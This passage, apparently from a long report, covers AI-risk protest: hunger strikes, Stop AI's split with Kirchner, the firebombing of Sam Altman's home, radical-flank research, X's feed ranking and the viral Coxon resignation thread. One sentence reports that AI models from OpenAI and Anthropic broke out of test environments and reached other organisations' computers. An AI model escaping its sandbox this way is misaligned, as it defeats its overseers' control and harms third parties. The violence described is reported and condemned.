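A few days after Reichstadter began, Michael Trazzi, who later organised the Stop the AI Race marches, started a second hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Both ended their fasts before Reichstadter did. One of the London strikers told the magazine Dazed that DeepMind's chief executive should act in line with his own statement that everyone might die because of this technology. Several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby office stopped to talk, but many more walked past looking at the ground. DeepMind did not respond to the strike.

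The strikes involved only three people but got a lot of coverage, including articles in The Verge and Business Insider. They won no concession. A hunger strike puts pressure on whoever would be blamed if the striker died. A government would be blamed for the death of a prisoner it was holding, but a company is much less likely to be blamed for the death of a man sitting on the pavement outside. Any response would only have kept the story in the news for another day.

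*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a wider study of protests over AI, suggests another reason. It examined 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or regulate AI systems. The outcome depended partly on how tangible the harm was, whether anyone could trace it to a particular organisation, and how much that organisation stood to lose by giving way. British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had set their exam grades, and Google employees halted the company's work on a military project called Maven.

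The hunger strikers had much less leverage. The harm they feared had not happened, no single company would clearly be responsible for it, and stopping would have required Anthropic or DeepMind to give up its main business. Google's employees could also refuse to do the work, an option the hunger strikers did not have. But the researchers chose varied and well-documented cases, so their collection can't show how often such protests succeed.

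### Stop AI's warning about Sam Kirchner

In autumn 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. Hall thought very frightened people "just kind of shut down", and the group began to talk about jobs and surveillance as well as extinction. Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat and stormed out of a planning meeting in November.

The account of what followed comes almost entirely from Stop AI's side. Hall says Kirchner came back, asked for access to the group's money and, when refused, struck him several times in the head. He also says Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI's public statement, as summarised by Transformer, describes an assault on a member who had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons. Both accounts may describe the same dispute, if Kirchner wanted the money for weapons. Kirchner later apologised, and Stop AI expelled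 him.

The group then told the police and the AI companies that Kirchner might be dangerous. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November, the day he missed his court hearing. Goldman reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". Members of Stop AI have said they knew of no specific threat. The two accounts seem to conflict, unless the callers were other people or the police record overstated what they said.

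No attack on OpenAI followed. The judge's warrant was for missing a hearing in the blockade case, not for threats. No court has tested the account of the assault, and Kirchner has not been present to give his own. Before disappearing, he posted that he was no longer associated with Stop AI.

Friends of the 27-year-old say he was under great strain and had become consumed by the thought that AI would harm his sister. Kaufmyn, who could tell he was depressed, wanted to help but found him guarded. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, publicly asked activists to stop telling people that AI might kill everyone by 2027, though the group had once marched behind a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All".

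Reporting a co-founder to the police is about the strongest evidence a small group can give of its commitment to non-violence. It was also bound to hurt Stop AI, since many people first heard of the group because of the lockdown. Its last public event of the year was a vigil outside City Hall, where members prayed for everyone's safety, including that of people who work at AI companies.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

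At about 3:30 am on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a gate. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Prosecutors say he tried to break in with a chair and threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside.

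Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that California has charged Moreno-Gama with eight offences, including two counts of attempted murder, and that federal prosecutors have added attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. The explosives charge carries five to 20 years. Federal prosecutors say he travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman and was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. His writings warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings described by Newsday (2026).

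Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and attributes what happened to a mental health crisis. Jenkins, the district attorney, said in April that there was no evidence of mental illness. She described him as someone who understood "what he believed his mission to be".

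The two sides have since disputed the medical evidence. The prosecution complained that most of a doctor's report was blacked out, Courthouse News reports, and Ward replied that her client had been seeing a psychiatrist since February and had more than one diagnosis. In July the court heard that one diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment instead of prosecution. The defence was not seeking diversion for the time being, according to Rodríguez (2026), in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*. Ward now said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. No court had yet ruled on whether he did what prosecutors allege, or why.

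Moreno-Gama had been in contact with both main protest groups. PauseAI says he joined its public chat server on Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore added that the server is separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising and that Moreno-Gama never held any official role.

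Stop AI says that several months before the attack, he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" According to the group, someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting.

Both groups say that he was never a member. The details come from the groups, which have an interest in minimising the connection, but investigators can easily check a message history, so it would be foolish to lie about one. On this evidence, he was a minor presence in open chat rooms, and nothing suggests that anyone in either group encouraged an attack or knew of one. Stop AI's rule kept talk of violence off its forum, but it also meant that nobody there heard any more from someone who had asked a worrying question.

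Two days after the attack, police arrested two other people when a gun went off near Altman's property. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Altman was the target, so it would be wrong to count the incident as a second attack by opponents of AI.

### The dispute over rhetoric

Within days, some people online were blaming "doomers", an often hostile label for people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, gave the fullest version of the argument, in Goldman's article. She argues that if prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, some anxious young follower looking for a purpose will eventually take extreme action, though she doesn't accuse Elmore or Eliezer Yudkowsky of advocating violence. She sees the OpenAI lockdown of November 2025 as a warning that the movement ignored.

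Critics can also point to the podcaster and activist John Sherman, whom the Center for AI Safety hired in 2025 to run its public engagement. The center, which had organised a 2023 statement on extinction risk, quickly parted ways with him when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. The writer Emile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism and a supporter of Stop AI, warned in 2025 that people worried about extinction might start talking about using force. So concern about violence predates the attack and doesn't come only from people who want AI built faster.

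PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack. Elmore said her organisation had been "really smeared" with a connection to the attack, and pointed to its explicit ban on violence and vetting of volunteers. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that peaceful organising matters more after an attack because it offers people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, also thought it wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups. He compared them with the Luddites, the English textile workers who, he said, began breaking machines after nobody listened to their complaints.

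Much of this argument fails to separate two claims that can both be true: almost everyone who hears that AI may cause extinction does nothing violent, and a warning can still raise the number of attacks if enough people hear it. If, hypothetically, a message reached 10 million people and moved one in five million to violence, it would produce two attackers. Moreno-Gama's case can't show whether warnings have this effect. He may have gone looking for groups that shared a fear he already had, and if the defence is right about psychosis, he might have fixated on some other danger had he never heard of this one.

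An attack by someone who believes a warning doesn't make the warning less true. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near Evan Hubinger's 10%, staying quiet about it would be a poor way to protect people. The harder problem for the movement is that its reasoning can be stretched. Stop AI argued in its necessity defence that a small crime is justified if it helps to prevent everyone's death, and someone could try to use the same premise to justify a large crime.

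There are good arguments against killing an AI executive. It would be murder, whatever the motive, and it wouldn't stop the company, which could appoint a replacement, or its competitors. It would also make a treaty harder to get. The people who most need these arguments have to hear them, but a slogan like "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die" doesn't include any of them.

### The radical flank effect

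Social scientists have studied for decades how a movement's most extreme members affect its moderate ones, which they call the radical flank effect. In theory, extremists could help the moderates by making them look reasonable by comparison, or hurt them by making the whole movement look unhinged.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how radical groups affect support for moderate groups in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group from the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the researchers varied the other group's aims and tactics. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used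 radical tactics, such as destroying property, but radical aims did not have this effect. The moderate group seemed less extreme in comparison with the radical tactics, and participants identified with it more.

A group that breaks the rules usually loses support. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people gave less support to movements that blocked roads or vandalised property. In five of the six, support for the cause itself also fell. Together, the two papers suggest that a blockade could harm Stop AI, help PauseAI and still leave fewer people in favour of halting AI development.

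There is less evidence from real protests. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil supporters disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

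That is a rise of 2.6 percentage points, about the margin of error for a single poll of that size, although polling the same people twice makes a change easier to detect. There was no comparison group of people who missed the protests. A United Nations climate summit was also under way that week, and people who followed it would have heard more about every climate group.

The result may carry over to AI only weakly. People have to know about the radical group before it can make anyone else look moderate. The M25 protests were hard to miss in Britain, whereas Stop AI locked an empty office and struggled to get reporters to a trial. People must also tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth is decades older than Just Stop Oil and has a very different name. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and overlapping histories, and Goldman had to explain that they were separate in an article after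 the attack on Altman's home.

The attack fits this research even less well, because nobody has shown that any faction carried it out. Participants in the experiments compared two organisations with different methods, whereas after April 2026 the public heard about one man and two groups whose forums he had used. Both groups had to explain their relationship to him. This seems more likely to have damaged the reputation of both than to have made either look moderate, but confirming that would require a survey of the same people before and after the attack.

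## How a warning spreads: feed ranking and the Coxon thread

The biggest protest about AI in London in 2026 drew about 1,000 people. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, posted a warning on X (formerly Twitter). Five days later the post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). A view is one recorded display of a post, and one person can account for many. Fewer than 169 million people therefore saw the warning, but nobody outside X knows how many.

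According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon had been an "obscure AI researcher" until that day, so very few of those views can have come from his own followers. Nearly all the rest came from amplification, much of it probably through feed ranking, the software that decides which posts a user sees and in what order.

### How X ranks posts

X's main feed, For You, mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts by strangers. X (2026) has published a description of how the software builds this feed, along with much of the code. When someone opens the feed, the software works roughly like this:

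1. It collects recent posts and reposts from the accounts the user follows. It also searches the rest of X for posts that resemble the ones this user has liked, replied to or shared. In the 2025 version of the system this produced about 1,700 candidates, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*.
2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
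3. For each remaining post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions. Eleven of them suggest interest, such as liking, replying, reposting or lingering on the post. The other four suggest annoyance: tapping "not interested", and muting, blocking or reporting the author.
4. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The annoyed actions have negative weights.
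5. It lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear several times, adjusts the scores of posts by strangers, and shows the posts with the highest totals.

The fourth step is the core of the system:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … + (weight₁₅ × probability₁₅)

Suppose the software has to choose between a friend's holiday photo and a warning about AI. This table uses invented numbers and only four of the 15 actions.

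| Action | Weight | Holiday photo | AI warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 20 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Repost | 10 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| "Not interested" | −60 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| **Score** | | **0.16** | **0.35** |

The photo's score is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.02 − 0.06 = 0.16. The warning's is 0.04 + 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.24 = 0.35, so the user sees the warning first, despite being less than half as likely to like it. Most of the warning's score comes from replies, and the published formula counts "everyone should read this" the same as "this is nonsense". But a post that provokes people can also rank low. If the chance of "not interested" doubles to 0.8%, the warning's score falls to 0.11, below the photo's.

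A repost adds to a post's score and makes the post a candidate for the feeds of everyone who follows the person reposting it. A post by someone with few followers can reach many people if users with many followers repost it early.

### What X publishes and what it withholds

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Bekavac and Mayer cite the weights from that time, under which one reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 likes if the post's author reacted to it. X's later releases were less informative. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights with a default value of zero, because X set the real values elsewhere. They listed 13 missing pieces in total, including the ranking model. When X published a rewritten system in January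 2026, it withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*.

The weights have since been made public again. In August 2026 X released much more code, and its head of product, Keith Coleman, said in an interview quoted on Slashdot that outsiders could run parts of the ranking system themselves. Peter Mick, a user who goes through each release with help from Claude, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that in December a like adds 0.708 points and a "not interested" subtracts 55.72, enough to cancel 78.7 likes. In August it subtracted 43.2. X has also built labels for posts that try to attract replies, and a labeled post may now get no points for the replies it receives. So the complaint that X rewards anything that starts an argument is probably less true in December than when Coxon posted.

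X still withholds the full-size model that makes the predictions. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* points out that outsiders can run only a small demonstration version. X also withholds the instructions it gives to the language models that look for spam, on the grounds that people would use them to cheat. Both omissions limit what outsiders can learn about a single post. Even someone who knows every weight can't calculate a real post's score, because the probabilities it depends on come from the withheld model.

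### Whether ranking favours alarming posts

Researchers can still study such a system by watching what it shows to different accounts. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) set up 1,120 accounts on X and had AI agents run them for 24 days, starting on the day of the November 2024 US presidential election. Each agent had one of 14 personas built from census data and a survey of political attitudes. The agent read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, look at the replies or move on. Every account browsed both the For You feed and the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first.

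Across more than 200,000 post displays, the For You feed contained more toxic, polarising and political material than the Following feed. It also contained more right-leaning posts, but not significantly more left-leaning ones. The size of these differences depended heavily on the persona's politics.

Comparing two feeds on the same account is a sensible design, because the account's history and interests are the same in both. But besides ordering posts differently from Following, For You adds posts from strangers, who may be ruder than the people one chooses to follow. Some of the difference might therefore remain even if X showed the same candidate posts at random. The agents also never replied or reposted, two of the actions that matter most in the formula, and X has since rewritten the system.

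Other researchers have found the same tendency. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) summarises earlier audits of X. One found that the feed favoured emotionally charged and toxic posts. In another, a randomised experiment, Milli and colleagues found that the feed amplified divisive posts that users said they did not want.

How much this matters to an individual user is less certain. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) covers the 2022 US midterm elections, just before Elon Musk's changes to the platform. Twitter's feed ranking changed how much election news, partisan content and low-quality information people saw, but these effects were small compared with the differences between left-leaning and right-leaning networks of followed accounts.

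None of these researchers measured warnings about AI. The ranking of that period probably favoured hostile and divisive posts. Coxon's thread was frightening but contained no insults or party politics, and it is unclear whether frightening posts get the same advantage.

### What Coxon posted

Coxon was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, so he gave up any gain from the company's coming stock market listing.

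The thread had seven posts. In the first, Coxon announced his resignation and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the second, he warned readers not to underestimate systems that would soon be able to "hack anything". In the third, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was not a marketing stunt. He added that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

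He then addressed why such people keep building it. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but expected everyone else to act irresponsibly and concluded that they must build it first. He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". The last two posts were more hopeful. Coxon thought agreements between American labs to slow down had become more feasible, said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, and urged other researchers to speak up.

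The thread contained no documents and described no specific wrongdoing, and some journalists objected. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes both of them and largely agrees, though she thinks a thread so light on detail might make it easier for other researchers to come forward. The criticism is fair if the thread is judged as whistleblowing, but it applies less well if the thread is read as testimony about what people inside the labs believe, which is how Coxon presented it.

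### The confirmations

Coxon posted in the evening, California time. By 07:33 UTC (12:33 a.m. in California), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had already reported a reply from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. Hubinger wrote, "Jacob is correct here", then gave the estimate of more than 10% within a decade and admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

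Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also posted a thread and said he was speaking for himself, not the company. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He added that researchers had only methods that could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

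Coxon claimed that AI developers privately fear extinction, and the thread also relied on the claim that AI could cause it. Hubinger, Marks and Benton are about as well placed as anyone to confirm the first claim, since they work with the people concerned, but they could offer only expert opinion on the second.

On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. His remark made news, but it came too late to explain the thread's reach, because the thread already had most of its views.

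### The press and the view counts

Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. Sceptics noticed that the newspaper's story appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo thinks this was an ordinary press embargo, which seems right, since organisations routinely time announcements this way. It does mean that the thread's first half-hour was not spontaneous.

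Coxon then gave interviews to Axios, Time and Wired, and by Wednesday he had a Wikipedia article. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini, who reports on AI, saw the thread in a group chat of journalists who cover neither technology nor AI, which she said had never happened before.

Axios reported over 115 million views on 9 September. By the afternoon of 10 September the count was over 150 million, according to Forlini. On the morning of 13 September it was 169 million, with 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts.

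The thread therefore got nearly nine-tenths of its views in about the first two days. Before ranking posts, the 2025 version of X's system dropped any that were more than 48 hours old. The 2026 description also mentions an age limit but doesn't give its length. This pattern would result from a cutoff like that, or from a loss of interest once most people who cared had seen the thread.

Some reports treated these views as a count of people. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press story, Huamani (2026) wrote that the posts reached "more than 100 million people overnight". But a person who scrolls past a post three times adds three views. The 169 million views are also for the opening post alone. The line about AI killing everyone is in the third post, so the count does not show how many people read it on X, though newspapers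 quoted it widely.

### The warnings that spread less

Better-known people had already said much the same. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares their numbers with Coxon's.

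Another useful comparison is Matt Shumer, an entrepreneur who had not quit a job. Around the time Sharma left, Shumer published a post that compared the moment to the eve of the pandemic. It drew 56 million views, according to Rude Vulture's *Joe Rogan Laughs Off The AI Executive That Quit*, but Rude Vulture is a minor outlet and the figure deserves some caution.

| Author | Date | Occasion | Views | Source |
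|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Left OpenAI | 6.1 million | Lichtenberg |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Left Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours | Lichtenberg |
| Matt Shumer | February 2026 | None | 56 million | Rude Vulture |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Left Anthropic | 169 million in five days | paddo |

Coxon's total is about 28 times Leike's. Compared with Sharma's over the same 48 hours, it is roughly 150 times as large.

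### Why this thread and not the others

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry. Pollsters found that Americans moved from an even split over data centres to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Leike had posted before most people had an opinion on the subject.

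The public mood could explain what happened with Leike and Coxon, but not with Sharma and Shumer. Both addressed the same public in February, and one got over 50 times as many views as the other, so something besides the public mood must be able to make a difference that large. Complaining about AI is also different from believing the warning, since a person can resent a higher electricity bill without believing that AI will kill anyone.

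Coxon told Wired that the thread's spread was "basically a question of timing". Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and gained access to other organisations' computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents seem a better explanation than data centres because they involve the danger the thread warned about, AI that its makers can't control. OpenAI's chief scientist had also published a post about the risks of racing two days before the thread.

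But the incidents can't fully explain the thread's spread either. In July, after the first incident, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter drew much less attention than the thread, even though its signatories included co-founders of Anthropic, who are far more senior than Coxon.

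The replies were decisive, according to paddo. After earlier resignations the companies' staff mostly kept quiet, but this time senior people agreed in public and one gave a number. A reader who might have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled junior employee could not so easily dismiss the head of alignment science. The timing also fits this explanation, because Hubinger replied within hours.

The July letter also counts against this explanation, since more than a thousand serving staff endorsed it. Defenders of the explanation could answer that the letter asked for something dry and technical, while Hubinger wrote that AI could "kill all humans!" Shumer's post shows that a warning can reach tens of millions without any such endorsement. The early spread may also have partly caused the confirmations, since senior researchers are more likely to respond to a thread that is already widely read.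 Those confirmations may then have caused more spread. X could test this by comparing views per minute just before and just after Hubinger's reply, but it has not published those figures.

The repost counts provide no evidence that Coxon's wording made people more likely to share his post. "Gambling with our lives" is easier to repeat than Leike's sentence about safety culture, but Sharma's "The world is in peril" is also short and frightening, and that post reached only a million views. It got about 5,000 reposts, or five per thousand views, while Coxon's got 164,000 from 169 million views, or about one per thousand. The comparison is unfair to Coxon, because a post's first viewers tend to be sympathetic and his reached many strangers. Still, anyone who credits the wording has to explain why Coxon's viewers were less likely to repost.

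Ranking alone can't explain why one post beat another under the same rules, and Sharma and Coxon posted only seven months apart. But it may have helped posts like Coxon's in general. In the December code, Mick found a feature, built but switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it got more than seven reposts per 100 likes. X calls this "negativity". Coxon's post had 164,000 reposts and 790,000 likes, or about 21 reposts per 100 likes, three times the threshold. With that rule in force, the thread would probably have reached far fewer people.

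That leaves luck, which is easy to underrate because small differences compound. Suppose that a post gets S views from its author's followers and the press, and that each view leads, through reposts and ranking, to R further views on average. As long as R is below 1, the total is

S + SR + SR² + … = S ÷ (1 − R)

If S were 1 million, an invented figure, a post with an R of 0.84 would end up with about 6 million views, roughly Leike's total, and one with an R of 0.994 would end up with about 167 million, roughly Coxon's. Raising R by less than a fifth therefore multiplies the total by more than 25. In practice R changes as a post reaches new audiences, but the gap between the two totals doesn't require a cause 28 times as strong. A slightly more worried public, a quick reply from Hubinger and one early repost by a popular account could together explain it.

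The best guess is that the summer's incidents and the confirmations explain most of the thread's spread, with the press launch supplying a large S. But four posts are too few to distinguish between five explanations, and a small change in who saw the thread in its first hour might have left Coxon with numbers like Leike's.

### How people come to copy each other

In an information cascade, people copy the visible choices of others, one after another, and set aside their own evidence. This can happen even if everyone reasons correctly.

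Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each person has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. People decide publicly, one at a time, whether to accept the claim. Each can see the earlier decisions but not the clues behind them. Anyone whose evidence is exactly balanced follows their own clue.

The first person has only their own clue, so they follow it. If the second person's clue agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, they have one clue on each side, so they follow their own. Either way, everyone watching can work out both clues from the choices.

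Suppose the first two people both accepted the claim. The third person knows of two clues in favour, so they should accept even if their own clue is against. Their choice therefore reveals nothing about their clue. The fourth person knows this and still has only two useful clues to learn from, so they copy as well, as does everyone after them.

If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the third person starts again from nothing. The possible results for the first two people are:

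- both right: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- both wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- one of each: 0.42, and the process restarts

A split only delays the outcome, so about 16% of cascades end in the wrong answer (0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49)).

A cascade's 16% error rate is lower than the 30% rate of a person deciding alone, but much higher than a crowd's could be. If 101 people voted secretly based on their own clues, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. In a cascade, the error rate stays at 16% whether the line contains ten people or ten million, because everyone after the second makes a choice that adds no evidence.

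A cascade is also fragile. The two early clues amount to odds of 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1. Someone with a contrary clue that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and should go against the crowd even if a million people have already joined it. If the others know how good that person's information is, they may well follow.

X differs from this model in ways that mostly make copying less reliable. In the model everyone sees who rejected the claim, whereas X shows how many people liked or reposted a thread but not how many read it and found it unconvincing. About 999 of every 1,000 views of Coxon's post led to no repost. Reposting is also a poor sign of belief, because people repost things to mock them or because everyone is talking about them. But readers of the thread could examine Coxon's reasoning, while people in the model see only others' conclusions.

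People in an information cascade copy others because they think those others know something, but repetition alone can also make a belief seem more plausible. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade, in an account that Lichtenberg summarises. Someone expresses a worry, others repeat it, and each repetition makes it seem more plausible to the next person, who repeats it too. The same post seen through five sources can feel like five separate warnings. People often judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, and a warning they have seen in their feed, on the news and in a group chat comes to mind very easily.

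The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the Anthropic staff's response a preference cascade, in which people reveal beliefs they already held once enough others have gone first. If he is right, their posts were more informative than copies would have been, because Hubinger and Marks did not get their views from Coxon. But they work for the same company, see the same internal results and talk to the same colleagues, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three researchers who reached the same view separately.

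### Why reach is not evidence

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if true ÷ chance of the observation if false)

Coxon's post got 169 million views, but that number tells us almost nothing about whether the warning is true. X's formula predicts what users will do and doesn't measure accuracy. Users reacted to a frightening statement by an insider, made at a nervous moment and backed by senior colleagues, and they would have reacted in much the same way if those insiders were all sincerely mistaken. The post was therefore about as likely to spread this widely if the warning was false as if it was true, so its reach doesn't change the odds. Leike's warning was similar, and Coxon's wasn't 28 times as likely to be true just because it got 28 times as many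 views.

The thread's view count carries some indirect information about whether the danger is real, because Hubinger and Marks would have been less willing to confirm the thread if the danger were imaginary, and without them it would have spread less. But anyone who already knows what Hubinger and Marks wrote learns nothing more about AI from the number of people who saw the thread.

By the same argument, the fact that the warning went viral is no reason to distrust it. In Kuran and Sunstein's theory, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. A reader who wants to know whether AI might cause extinction has to look at other evidence, some of it much older than the thread. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing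 control of advanced AI.

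## Paid creators and the contest for influence

There is no sign that anyone paid to spread Jacob Coxon's thread. Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by resigning, which Fortune (2026) noted protects him from the charge that he stood to make millions. But many other warnings reach the public through sponsorships, grants and advertising. Groups worried about extinction have funded a few specialist YouTube channels for years, and since 2025 have also paid popular creators who normally cover other subjects. The AI industry pays creators too, sometimes far more per deal, and its best-documented political campaign was less open about who was paying.

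### From sponsor to video

ControlAI, the British group that lobbies politicians about extinction risk, got just over 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and the first months of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million views. A ControlAI-sponsored episode of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science channel, got 1.8 million.

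The SciShow episode therefore got about 225 times as many views as everything on ControlAI's own channel. The ratio is so high mostly because ControlAI's channel is small, and judging whether the sponsorship was good value would require knowing its price. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told the Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap" and that people now get much of their information from creators.

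Advocacy groups may contact creators, or creators may apply to them for funding. Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, has said that ControlAI contacted him about collaborating. The Future of Life Institute instead takes applications through a grant programme called the Digital Media Accelerator. Most of the creators these groups approach are science educators or people who already post about AI. They include the hosts of Veritasium, which has more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on TikTok about using AI.

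The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* lists three priority topics since September 2026: the industry's "race-to-replace", harmful incidents involving advanced AI, and the possibility of losing control of it. The institute especially wants creators who will keep including AI safety in their regular output. It requires every creator it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform".

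Editorial control is the hardest part to judge from outside. A list of topics is much less restrictive than a script, but a funder with plenty of applicants doesn't need a script because it can pick people who already agree with it. In *Videos covering AI news and politics*, a pitch for donations on Manifund, one creator promised, without needing a sponsor's direction, to focus on extinction, encourage viewers to contact lawmakers, and avoid exaggerating AI's water use for effect.

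SciShow is a less comfortable case because the channel took money to broadcast a warning that Green partly doubts. He told the Inquirer that he takes several points of view seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He also pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with both critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

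*Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a post on the blog fromjason.xyz, is the fullest criticism of the episode. The blogger thinks extinction warnings distract from the harm AI already does. An ordinary sponsor buys a short advertisement inside a video on a subject the channel has chosen, but here, the blogger objects, "The video itself is the advertisement." The blogger also noticed that Green left out the word "extinction" when he read aloud a one-sentence expert statement about "the risk of extinction from AI".

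That omission is a small clue about who controlled the script. ControlAI used the word three times on its web page for the episode's viewers, so it had no obvious reason to want the word cut. SciShow may have insisted on a milder version. The blogger suspects instead that the makers wanted viewers to be worried enough to click, but not so worried that they would ask questions.

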